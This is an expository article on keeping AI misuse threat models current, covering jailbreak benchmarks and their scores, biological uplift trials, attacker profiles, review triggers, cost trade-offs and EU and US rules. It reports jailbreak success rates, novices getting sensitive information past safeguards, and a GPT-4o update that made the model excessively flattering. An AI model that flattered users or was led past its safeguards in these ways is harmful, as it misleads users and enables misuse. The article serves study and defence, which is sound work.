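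A test can also become too easy. If every model already refuses 99% of the prompts, better safeguards can hardly change the score. HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests from 2024, has moved some way in this direction. Its plain requests succeeded only 18.4% of the time across the ten models tested in *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025).

### New attacks or comparable scores

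*Jailbreak Distillation* describes how to renew a test automatically. A program applies existing attack methods to 200 harmful requests, tries the resulting prompts on four small models, and keeps those that work on the most models. Researchers then test every model on the same prompts, so scores within one edition are comparable. To make a new edition, they add newer attacks and models and run the program again.

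Zhang and colleagues made the comparison on ten models that had played no part in building the test. The prompts that had worked on the most small models succeeded 81.8% of the time on these ten. But a test made of these prompts could reliably distinguish only 32 of the 45 pairs of models, because a prompt that defeats nearly every model is little help in judging which is safer. The old HarmBench requests distinguished 34. Choosing the best prompts for each harmful request in turn lowered the success rate to 73.3% but raised the number of distinguishable pairs to 38. An old test can therefore remain useful for comparing models even after it no longer represents current attacks well.

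The other approach is a versioned standard, in which an organisation publishes numbered editions and documents what changed. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that develops AI benchmarks, does this. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models with 264 harmful requests, first plainly worded and then inside known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, and they call this 7.57-percentage-point increase the resilience gap. They keep the attacks secret so that developers can't train models on them, although authorised reviewers can see them.

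The previous benchmark release, version 0.5, had found a gap of 19.8 points. Maple and colleagues warn against reading the smaller new figure as a large improvement in safety, because the models, requests, attacks and scoring all changed. The three smallest models in the new test had an average gap of about 21 points, while three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Much of the apparent progress could therefore come from the choice of models.

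The scores also call for caution because an automated judge decided which answers were unsafe. Compared with human labels, it passed 16.4% of the unsafe answers and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. These error rates can't apply to the main test, because a judge that flags 37.9% of safe answers would report an unsafe share of at least 37.9%, not the 18.65% it reported. The human-labelled answers were probably harder to judge than the rest, so nobody can use these error rates to correct the published scores. The next version will use a new judge, and that alone could change the scores.

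Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest keeping some tasks stable for comparison over time and adding a live set from recent attacks. They compare a good benchmark to a consumer price index, whose basket changes as people buy different things. The stable tasks show whether a model has improved on the same attacks, and the live set shows whether it can handle current ones. The evidence above supports this combination, though nobody appears to have tested it against the alternatives.

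A price index also shows how to connect two editions. The statistician prices the old and new baskets in the same month, and a red team can likewise run the old and new attacks on the same model. Suppose 20% of last year's attacks worked on model A. This year's attacks work 35% of the time on model A and 28% on its successor, model B. Someone who compares last year's 20% with this year's 28% will think that safeguards have got worse. But on the same attacks model B does better than model A, and its score on last year's scale would be about

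$$20\% \times \frac{28}{35} = 16\%$$

This assumes that model B's advantage is the same on both sets of attacks. Running the fixed core on model B would test this assumption. The 28% still belongs in the threat model because it is the better estimate of what current attacks can do.

The core should include attacks that failed. In the MLCommons test, attacks that disguised the request with codes or unusual characters were among the least successful, possibly because some models couldn't decode them. A more capable successor might decode the same prompt and answer it. The team should also keep the core private and save every answer, so it can rescore earlier answers whenever it changes the judge.

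### RAND's null result and how it spread

Uplift trials compare what people achieve with and without an AI system. RAND, a US research organisation, published an early one in January 2024 as *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). Fifteen small teams played groups planning a biological attack. Four had only the internet, and the other 11 also had one of two language models from summer 2023. The teams had seven weeks, with at most 80 hours of work per member, and eight experts scored how feasible each plan was. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between plans made with and without a model.

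So few teams could have revealed only a very large effect. For a simple comparison of four teams with 11 to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, that difference would have to be roughly

$$(1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{11}} \approx 1.6$$

standard deviations of the teams' scores. That is enough to lift an average team into about the top 5%. Mouton and colleagues wrote that differences between the people in the teams probably mattered much more than access to a model. They also said that they had not measured how far the models fell short, and advised people to monitor newer ones.

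But Mouton and colleagues also reported as a key finding that planning such an attack "currently lies beyond" what the models could assist with, which is a stronger claim than finding no significant difference. The news site DailyAI called it "comforting" that no team had produced a workable plan, though it quoted Mouton's warning about future models. OpenAI concluded from its own experiment that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". Walsh (2024) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that critics objected to a statistical correction that changed which of OpenAI's results counted as significant. A research review co-written by Sara Hooker of the AI company Cohere described the existing studies as nascent and often speculative, but said they suggested that current models "do not pose an immediate risk". A maintainer who recorded only these conclusions would have had a reassuring statement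 about AI in general, based on a few experiments with models from 2023.

RAND published the opposite view the following year. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argued that models could already guide motivated users and that earlier assessments had underestimated the risk because of mistaken assumptions and inadequate tests. Their examples are a reason to doubt the earlier reassurance, but without a comparison group they can't show how much a model adds to what people could do without it. "RAND found no effect" was therefore out of date as a summary of both RAND's work and the models.

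### Two trials with the models of mid-2025

In February 2026, two research teams published trials with novices who had used nearly the same models, and their results looked very different.

The larger study took place in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models. The models' safety classifiers were switched off. The participants worked alone for eight weeks in summer 2025 on tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

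The AI group did get further, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

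Few participants succeeded, so the main result is only weak evidence of no effect. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the success rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate, because later models are better, people are getting more practice with them, and some models now come with tools that automate laboratory work.

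The other trial took place entirely on computers. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and programming tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts who had no AI on three of the four tests where a comparison was possible. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

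These results need some discounting, because only ten people supplied the answers for six of the eight tests, and the experts had 15 to 30 minutes a question while the novices had ample time. But the models working alone often did better than the novices who used them, so the novices weren't getting everything the models could offer. A more practised attacker might gain more.

| Trial | Models | Participants | Task | Result | What it leaves open |
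|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | Two from summer 2023 | 15 teams of researchers | Writing an attack plan | No significant difference | Any effect that wasn't very large |
| Hong and colleagues | Leading models of mid-2025 | 153 novices working alone | Eight weeks of laboratory work | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without | A gain of up to about 2.6 times on a typical task |
| Zhang and colleagues | Leading models of mid-2025 | 57 novices | Questions and programming | 4.16 times as accurate with AI | Whether the gain carries over to a laboratory |

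Since the models were so similar, the kind of task probably explains most of the difference between the two 2026 results. Many novices could get a good answer from a model but still couldn't carry out the work. RAND's null result was a poor basis for general reassurance, because the effect on written questions was already large in 2025. But later evidence hasn't simply overturned it, since the best trial so far of novices doing practical laboratory work also found little effect.

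Each result's entry in the threat model should list the models, participants and task alongside its expiry date. Laboratory trials are slow. Hong and colleagues' participants finished in August 2025, and the results came out six months later. A team can't run such a trial for every new model, but it can repeat a computer-based test within days. A clear jump in the computer-based results would be a good reason to treat the last laboratory result as expired and pay for a new trial, though it wouldn't show how large the laboratory effect had become.

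### Choosing which attackers to imitate

Most of this evidence concerns novices who type questions into a chatbot. Automated agents pose a different threat because they can operate software themselves. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven AI agents and found that the agents could choose specialised biology software and take the initial steps in using it. They think this could reduce the expertise an attacker needs, and recommend testing what the agents can design. A trial in which novices had to do everything themselves doesn't measure what an attacker could do with such an agent.

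Red teams also need to test a person working with an agent separately from an agent working alone. *Beyond Automation* (2026) describes an experiment in which 40 people each spent eight hours trying to break into identical test networks. Half had an AI coding agent, and half worked without any language model. When the researchers ran the agent by itself, it gained no foothold on any internal computer. A team that tested only the agent might conclude that the network was safe from AI-assisted attack, although a person could help the agent past the point where it got stuck. This result comes from one agent with one model, and a stronger model might get further alone.

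Testing novices alone would miss a group whose members can divide the work. Most of RAND's teams combined research, biology and AI experience, but two had operational experience without much knowledge of biology or AI, and one knew AI well but lacked the rest. Varying its own testers in the same way is an easy way for a company to find out which kind of knowledge matters. If people who know the model well succeed much more often than people who know the crime, the safeguard mainly has to withstand skilled prompting.

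No company can imagine every attacker, so it helps to let outsiders volunteer to test its safeguards. The AI Security Institute suggests continuous testing or a bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding new ways past the safeguards. Developers can then use the effort testers spent as an input to a model that estimates how many real attackers the safeguards would deter. A bounty won't attract criminals who prefer to keep a profitable method secret, and the number of submissions depends partly on the size of the reward.

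The profiles should reflect the attackers whom investigators have seen, plus at least one who is more capable, since the most skilled attackers are the hardest to catch. But a test can't show how common each type of attacker is. Suppose that in testing, novices succeed in 2% of their attempts against the voice-cloning company and specialists succeed in 40%. If novices make 10,000 real attempts a year and specialists make 50, novices will commit 200 successful frauds and specialists will commit 20. If specialists make 1,000 attempts instead, they will succeed 400 times and become the larger problem, even though the test results are the same.

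## Deciding when and how to revise the safeguards

If specialists do start making twenty times as many attempts, someone at the voice-cloning company has to decide what to change. NIST recommends that developers plan how they will update their threat profiles and refine their safeguards as the profiles change. It also recommends clear responsibilities for responding to incidents, but lets each company decide who has them. The division of work below is a suggestion, not an established standard.

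### Owners, expiry dates and overruling

Every entry in the threat model needs one named owner. At the voice-cloning company, the head of customer support could own the victim entry, because support receives complaints first, and the lead investigator could own the attacker entry. The engineer who built the classifier should supply evidence for the route entry but not own it, since people are slow to conclude that something they built has stopped working.

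When an entry reaches its expiry date, the owner renews it with newer evidence, revises it or marks it as unknown. The safeguard stays on in the meantime, because otherwise a missed meeting could switch off a fraud filter. But if the entry "fraudsters mostly call people over 70" expired in June, a manager can't cite it in July to reject a filter for payroll fraud.

The owner should be able to tighten a safeguard alone if the company could undo the change within a day, but weakening one should also need the agreement of someone who isn't responsible for sales. The chief executive should be able to overrule both, but only in writing, with a reason and a new expiry date. For misuse that could kill many people, the person in charge of the launch shouldn't have the final word. Written reasons also let the company check later who was right. NIST suggests a similar check, in which developers compare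 their past risk predictions for released models with what those models went on to do.

### Schedules and triggers

If a company reviews its safeguards once a year, a change that could come at any time waits six months on average before anyone considers it. If the company adds event triggers that catch 70% of changes within a week, the average delay falls to about two months, nearly all of it due to the 30% that no trigger catches.

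Those missed changes are the reason to keep the schedule. If victims get gradually younger over three years, no single event will alert anyone. But a company that reviewed its safeguards only in December would have taken eleven months to consider the sexualised images that people made with Grok in January 2026. NIST recommends both periodic refinement and updates when new information about real harm arrives. In June, NIST (2026) also announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as support for continuous monitoring and updating. The right interval still depends on how fast attackers change.

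Four kinds of event should bring a review forward:

| Trigger | Example at the voice-cloning company | First thing to check |
|---|---|---|
| A new capability | The model can now hold a live conversation in a cloned voice | Whether the red-team tests include live calls |
| A new access route | A messaging app builds the service in | Who can now use it without an account |
| A source that contradicts the entry | A bank finds that most of its voice-fraud victims are under 40 | Whether the bank changed how it records fraud |
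| Victims with no safeguard | Payroll clerks want to report fraud, but the only channel is a phone line for pensioners | Whether that line can take their reports |

Even a routine release can bring a new capability. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI thought the cause might have been a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. That was a malfunction, but a similar combination could weaken a model's refusals.

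Mengesha and colleagues offer a more formal trigger, based on whether exposure and the rate of harm per unit of exposure are rising or falling. If both are rising, the harm is "escalating" and needs an urgent response. If exposure is rising but the rate is falling, the harm is "mitigating" and needs continued monitoring. If fewer people are exposed but the rate is rising, the harm is "concentrating", and the people still exposed need targeted protection. If both are falling, the harm is "receding" and may need nothing more.

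A company that used these labels alone would miss some important changes. The chatbot conversations about self-harm were labeled probably "mitigating", although the estimated number of bad replies had risen by a factor of 1.7. The calculation that allows for uncertainty also labels a result "unclassifiable" whenever either trend is flat, which could happen if the fraud rate doubled while the number of customers stayed the same. A sharp rise in either the number of victims or the rate should trigger a review whatever the label.

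A review after an incident also needs records. Ezell and colleagues list three kinds for incidents involving AI agents: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. Suppose a fraudster has an agent phone 500 pensioners. The classifier may have missed the script, or the outside phone service may have had no limit on calls. Without the tool records, the owner might retrain the classifier when the company should have limited the calls. If the company deletes its logs after 30 days and a bank's complaint arrives after 60, the owner won't have the logs needed to tell which safeguard failed.

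### The cost of each mistake

A company can keep an outdated safeguard too long, or it can add a new one for every alarming headline. Let $p$ be the probability that a reported change is real, and $L$ the harm that a new safeguard would prevent before the next review if it is. Let $B$ be the burden on honest users over the same period, plus whatever the company can't recover if it later removes the safeguard. Adding the safeguard is worthwhile if

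$$pL > B, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{B}{L}$$

Suppose a newspaper reports that fraudsters are cloning the voices of bank staff. If the report is true, a filter for scripts about "securing your account" could prevent $300,000 in losses over the next three months. The filter would cost honest customers $15,000 worth of time, and the company could remove it in an afternoon. It is worth adding if the chance that the report is true exceeds 5%.

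Requiring identity documents from every customer might prevent the same losses, but it would cost $90,000 over the three months and lose the company another $120,000 from customers who leave permanently. To justify that, the probability that fraud has changed would need to be 70%. The newspaper story might be enough to justify the filter, but before asking for documents the company should find out whether fraud has changed or only the reporting of it.

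If ten filters each block a different 0.5% of honest requests, together they turn away 5% of the company's legitimate business. Each filter therefore needs its own expiry date. An outdated safeguard keeps blocking honest requests and takes up reviewers who could be working on current fraud.

NIST notes that once a model's weights (its parameters) are widely available, developers have very little ability to roll back the release or stop people from modifying the model. With a hosted service, a company that has misjudged the attackers can quickly tighten the safeguards. It should therefore require much stronger evidence that its threat model is right before it releases weights.

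### Misuse that nobody has observed

For rare catastrophes, waiting for observed cases is a poor rule. Suppose that AI-assisted attacks with a biological weapon would happen once every 20 years on average. The chance of seeing none in three years is

$$e^{-3/20} \approx 86\%$$

Three years without an attack are certain if the risk is zero and almost as likely if the risk is small, so they hardly help to tell the two apart. After $t$ years without an attack, the 95% upper limit on the yearly rate is about $3/t$, which after three years is still one attack a year. The first observed attack would also be the disaster that the safeguard was meant to prevent.

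Reviewers need early evidence, such as capability tests, failed attempts at misuse, and misuse of similar models. NIST recommends looking at comparable models that are already in use. It also advises developers to consider a margin of safety, because attackers keep learning after a release, and to make it larger when a risk is more severe or less certain.

The case against such safeguards is that they certainly burden honest users but might not prevent misuse. If a service gets 10 million honest biology questions a year and refuses 0.5% of them, it turns away 50,000, including some from students, doctors and vaccine researchers. A safeguard that was justified without observed misuse may also stay forever, because a lack of misuse can't show that it is unnecessary. Attackers may not need the model, too. NIST acknowledges that they may already have better tools, and that controls on physical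 materials may matter more.

Schuett, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research non-profit, commented on the first draft of NIST's guidelines in 2024. They thought few models, if any, posed serious risks at the time, and that companies unsure whether the guidelines covered them might become overly cautious. They wanted lighter practices for developers of less capable models. Their risk assessment applied to the models of 2024 and needs an expiry date like any other, but the argument for proportionate safeguards doesn't depend on that assessment.

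These objections work well against a broad block based only on an imagined scenario. They are weaker against a narrow one based on a test. A developer can block only the steps where tests show that its model adds the most, and give verified researchers access to the rest. It can also write down in advance what would lead it to lift the block, such as a trial in which novices with the model do no better than novices without it. The trial would have to be large enough to detect a modest effect, which the laboratory trials so far were not. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft on how to measure this kind of effect, is open for comment until 22 February 2027. ("SI" stands for superintelligence, the term NIST now uses.)

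### Revising the entry on sexual images

Suppose the company that took its 96% figure from Deeptrace runs an image and video generator, and its threat model describes sexual image abuse as the work of forum hobbyists who make fake videos of celebrities. The 2023 case in Almendralejo should have triggered a review, because the victims were schoolgirls and the company had no safeguard for them. Victim surveys later contradicted its assumption that the victims were celebrities, and Grok gave abusers a new way to make the images.

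The Almendralejo case was enough to add classmates to the threat model, and the surveys then justified spending money on safeguards for them. The owner keeps the old entry, because people still want fakes of celebrities, and adds a second one:

| Part | Existing entry | New entry |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A forum hobbyist with patience and some technical skill | A pupil with a phone, a few minutes and no technical skill |
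| Victim | Famous women | Classmates, both girls and boys, in unknown proportions |
| Tool | Face-swapping software on the hobbyist's own computer | An ordinary image app or chatbot |
| Route | A video on a public site | A photo from social media, a short request, a group chat |
| Frequency | Estimated from counts of public videos | Taken from a national survey where one exists, otherwise unknown |
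| Severity | Judged partly by the number of views | Judged partly by whether the victim sees the viewers at school every day |

A list of famous faces can't protect a fourteen-year-old who isn't famous, so the new classifier has to recognise any edit that undresses or sexualises a real person, without identifying who it is. It checks the uploaded photo and the finished image as well as the prompt, because a harmless-looking prompt can still produce a nude. If the person might be a minor, it blocks every sexual edit.

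Suppose users edit 2 million photos of people a month, and 2,000 of those edits are attempts to undress someone. A classifier with a false negative rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 0.5% would stop 1,800 of the attempts and 9,990 harmless edits, such as edits to swimwear advertisements. About 85% of the edits it stops would be harmless. The company should block the edit automatically but ban the user only after a person has reviewed the case. It should also measure error rates separately for images of girls, boys, women and men, using material it can lawfully hold.

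The old reporting form asked for an account and a link to a public video. A pupil whose picture is in a private chat has neither. The new channel lets pupils, parents and teachers report without an account, and doesn't ask them to send the image, which may be illegal to share. Software on the pupil's phone can calculate a hash of the image, and the company can compare it with the hashes of images its service produced. An exact hash fails if someone has cropped or compressed the picture, so the company also needs one that tolerates small changes. Few young victims go to the police, so the company should tell schools about the channel.

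In the old tests, skilled red-teamers tried to get sexual videos of celebrities. The new tests add someone who uploads an ordinary photo, types one sentence and gives up after five minutes. Even a low success rate matters in this added test, because so many people could try the same thing.

Testers can't use real pupils' photos. NIST warns that imitating attackers realistically can be unethical, for example with non-consensual intimate images, and recommends substitute tasks that are at least as easy as the real harm. Testers could use photos of consenting adults and ask for edits that stop short of nudity, such as removing a coat, with the classifier temporarily set to block those edits. This tests whether the classifier detects the edit, but not whether it recognises children. That needs a separate test by specialists who can legally run it. The old celebrity tests stay in the core set.

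The company should decide what would reverse the revision before it has results to defend. Mengesha and colleagues' template for monitoring questions helps make this condition precise. It specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, what counts as harm and over what period. For example, the company could ask how many pupils aged 12 to 17 with photos online in a given country had someone at school turn one of those photos into a sexual image in the past school year.

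A fall in that number isn't enough reason to remove the safeguard, which may have caused the fall. The company should also look at blocked attempts. If pupils report fewer cases but users still try 2,000 times a month, the classifier is still needed. If attempts have almost stopped too, and a test shows that users haven't just found wording that evades the classifier, the company can reduce the number of reviewers and see whether attempts return. Follow-up interviews could also show that many pupils who answered yes had misunderstood the question, which would be a reason to lower the estimated frequency. A fall in news coverage wouldn't be a reason to reduce the number of reviewers or lower the estimate.

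### What the law requires

In the European Union, this revision is now partly a legal matter. Since 2 December 2026, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments to the AI Act, has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or that make child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems built for that purpose and ordinary ones that foreseeably produce such images and lack adequate safeguards.

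Those safeguards must reliably prevent the images, take account of foreseeable misuse, and "correct observed or reported misuse". The law doesn't mention a threat model, but a company whose filter recognised only celebrities would probably struggle to meet that standard. For images of adults, the ban doesn't cover edits that expose no more of the body and don't change the nature of a sexual act, so changing the background of a nude photo is not an offence.

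The AI Act's general monitoring duties are less immediate and apply to providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those for remote biometric identification. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, providers must have a written monitoring plan and collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the plan.

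Providers must also report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them, according to Better Regulation's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024). The European Union's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty. But the duty will have little to apply to until the rules that define high-risk systems take effect, which the omnibus postponed to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

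Even after those dates, most systems already on the market will come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly, not merely because a new kind of attacker or victim appears.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* explains that those whose models pose "systemic risks" must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office and national authorities. The Commission's 2025 draft guidance on incident reports doesn't cover this duty. Mengesha and colleagues write that the code of practice for these models calls for monitoring after release, but that neither the code nor the Act specifies how to analyse the data. Companies that voluntarily sign the code also commit to reassessing their safety frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if they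 have reason to think a framework is no longer adequate.

California's SB 53 and, from 2027, New York's RAISE Act apply to only a handful of developers. Mengesha and colleagues point out that these developers must report only incidents involving catastrophic harm, security breaches or loss of control over a model, and that the reports needn't be public. A fake nude of a classmate, for example, would not have to be reported. SB 53 also requires the largest developers to review their published safety frameworks at least once a year and to justify any material change within 30 days.

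NIST's misuse guidelines come closest to the procedure described here because they recommend updating the threat profiles themselves, but they are voluntary and unfinished. The second draft dates from January 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* records that the consultation closed that March and lists no final version. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes a meeting of more than 400 people on handling AI incidents, including misuse, and lists updated incident-response guidelines as future work.

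| Rule | Updating | Reporting |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on sexual images | Safeguards must correct observed or reported misuse | No separate duty in the ban |
| EU rules for high-risk systems, mostly postponed | Monitoring throughout a system's lifetime, but no explicit duty to revise a threat model | Serious incidents, within 15 days at most |
| EU rules and code for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Signatories reassess their safety frameworks at least yearly | Serious incidents |
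| California's SB 53 | Yearly review of the safety framework | Catastrophic harm, security breaches, loss of control |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Yearly review of the safety framework | Much the same as in California |
| NIST's draft guidelines | Update threat profiles and refine safeguards, voluntarily | Share verified misuse reports, voluntarily |

### What laboratories have committed to

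AI companies' own frameworks have tied reviews mainly to the growth of their models. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, called for new evaluations whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) more than doubled. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, set the maximum interval between evaluations at a fourfold increase in effective compute or three months, whichever came first. In May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase and after every three months of further training. All three companies have since rewritten these documents, and California law now requires the largest developers to review their frameworks at least once a year.

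Effective compute is a sensible trigger for revising safeguards when models gain new capabilities, but it won't show that schoolchildren have started using a two-year-old model against their classmates. Companies sometimes revise safeguards because of what attackers have done. Anthropic, for example, improved its detection after the study of banned accounts.
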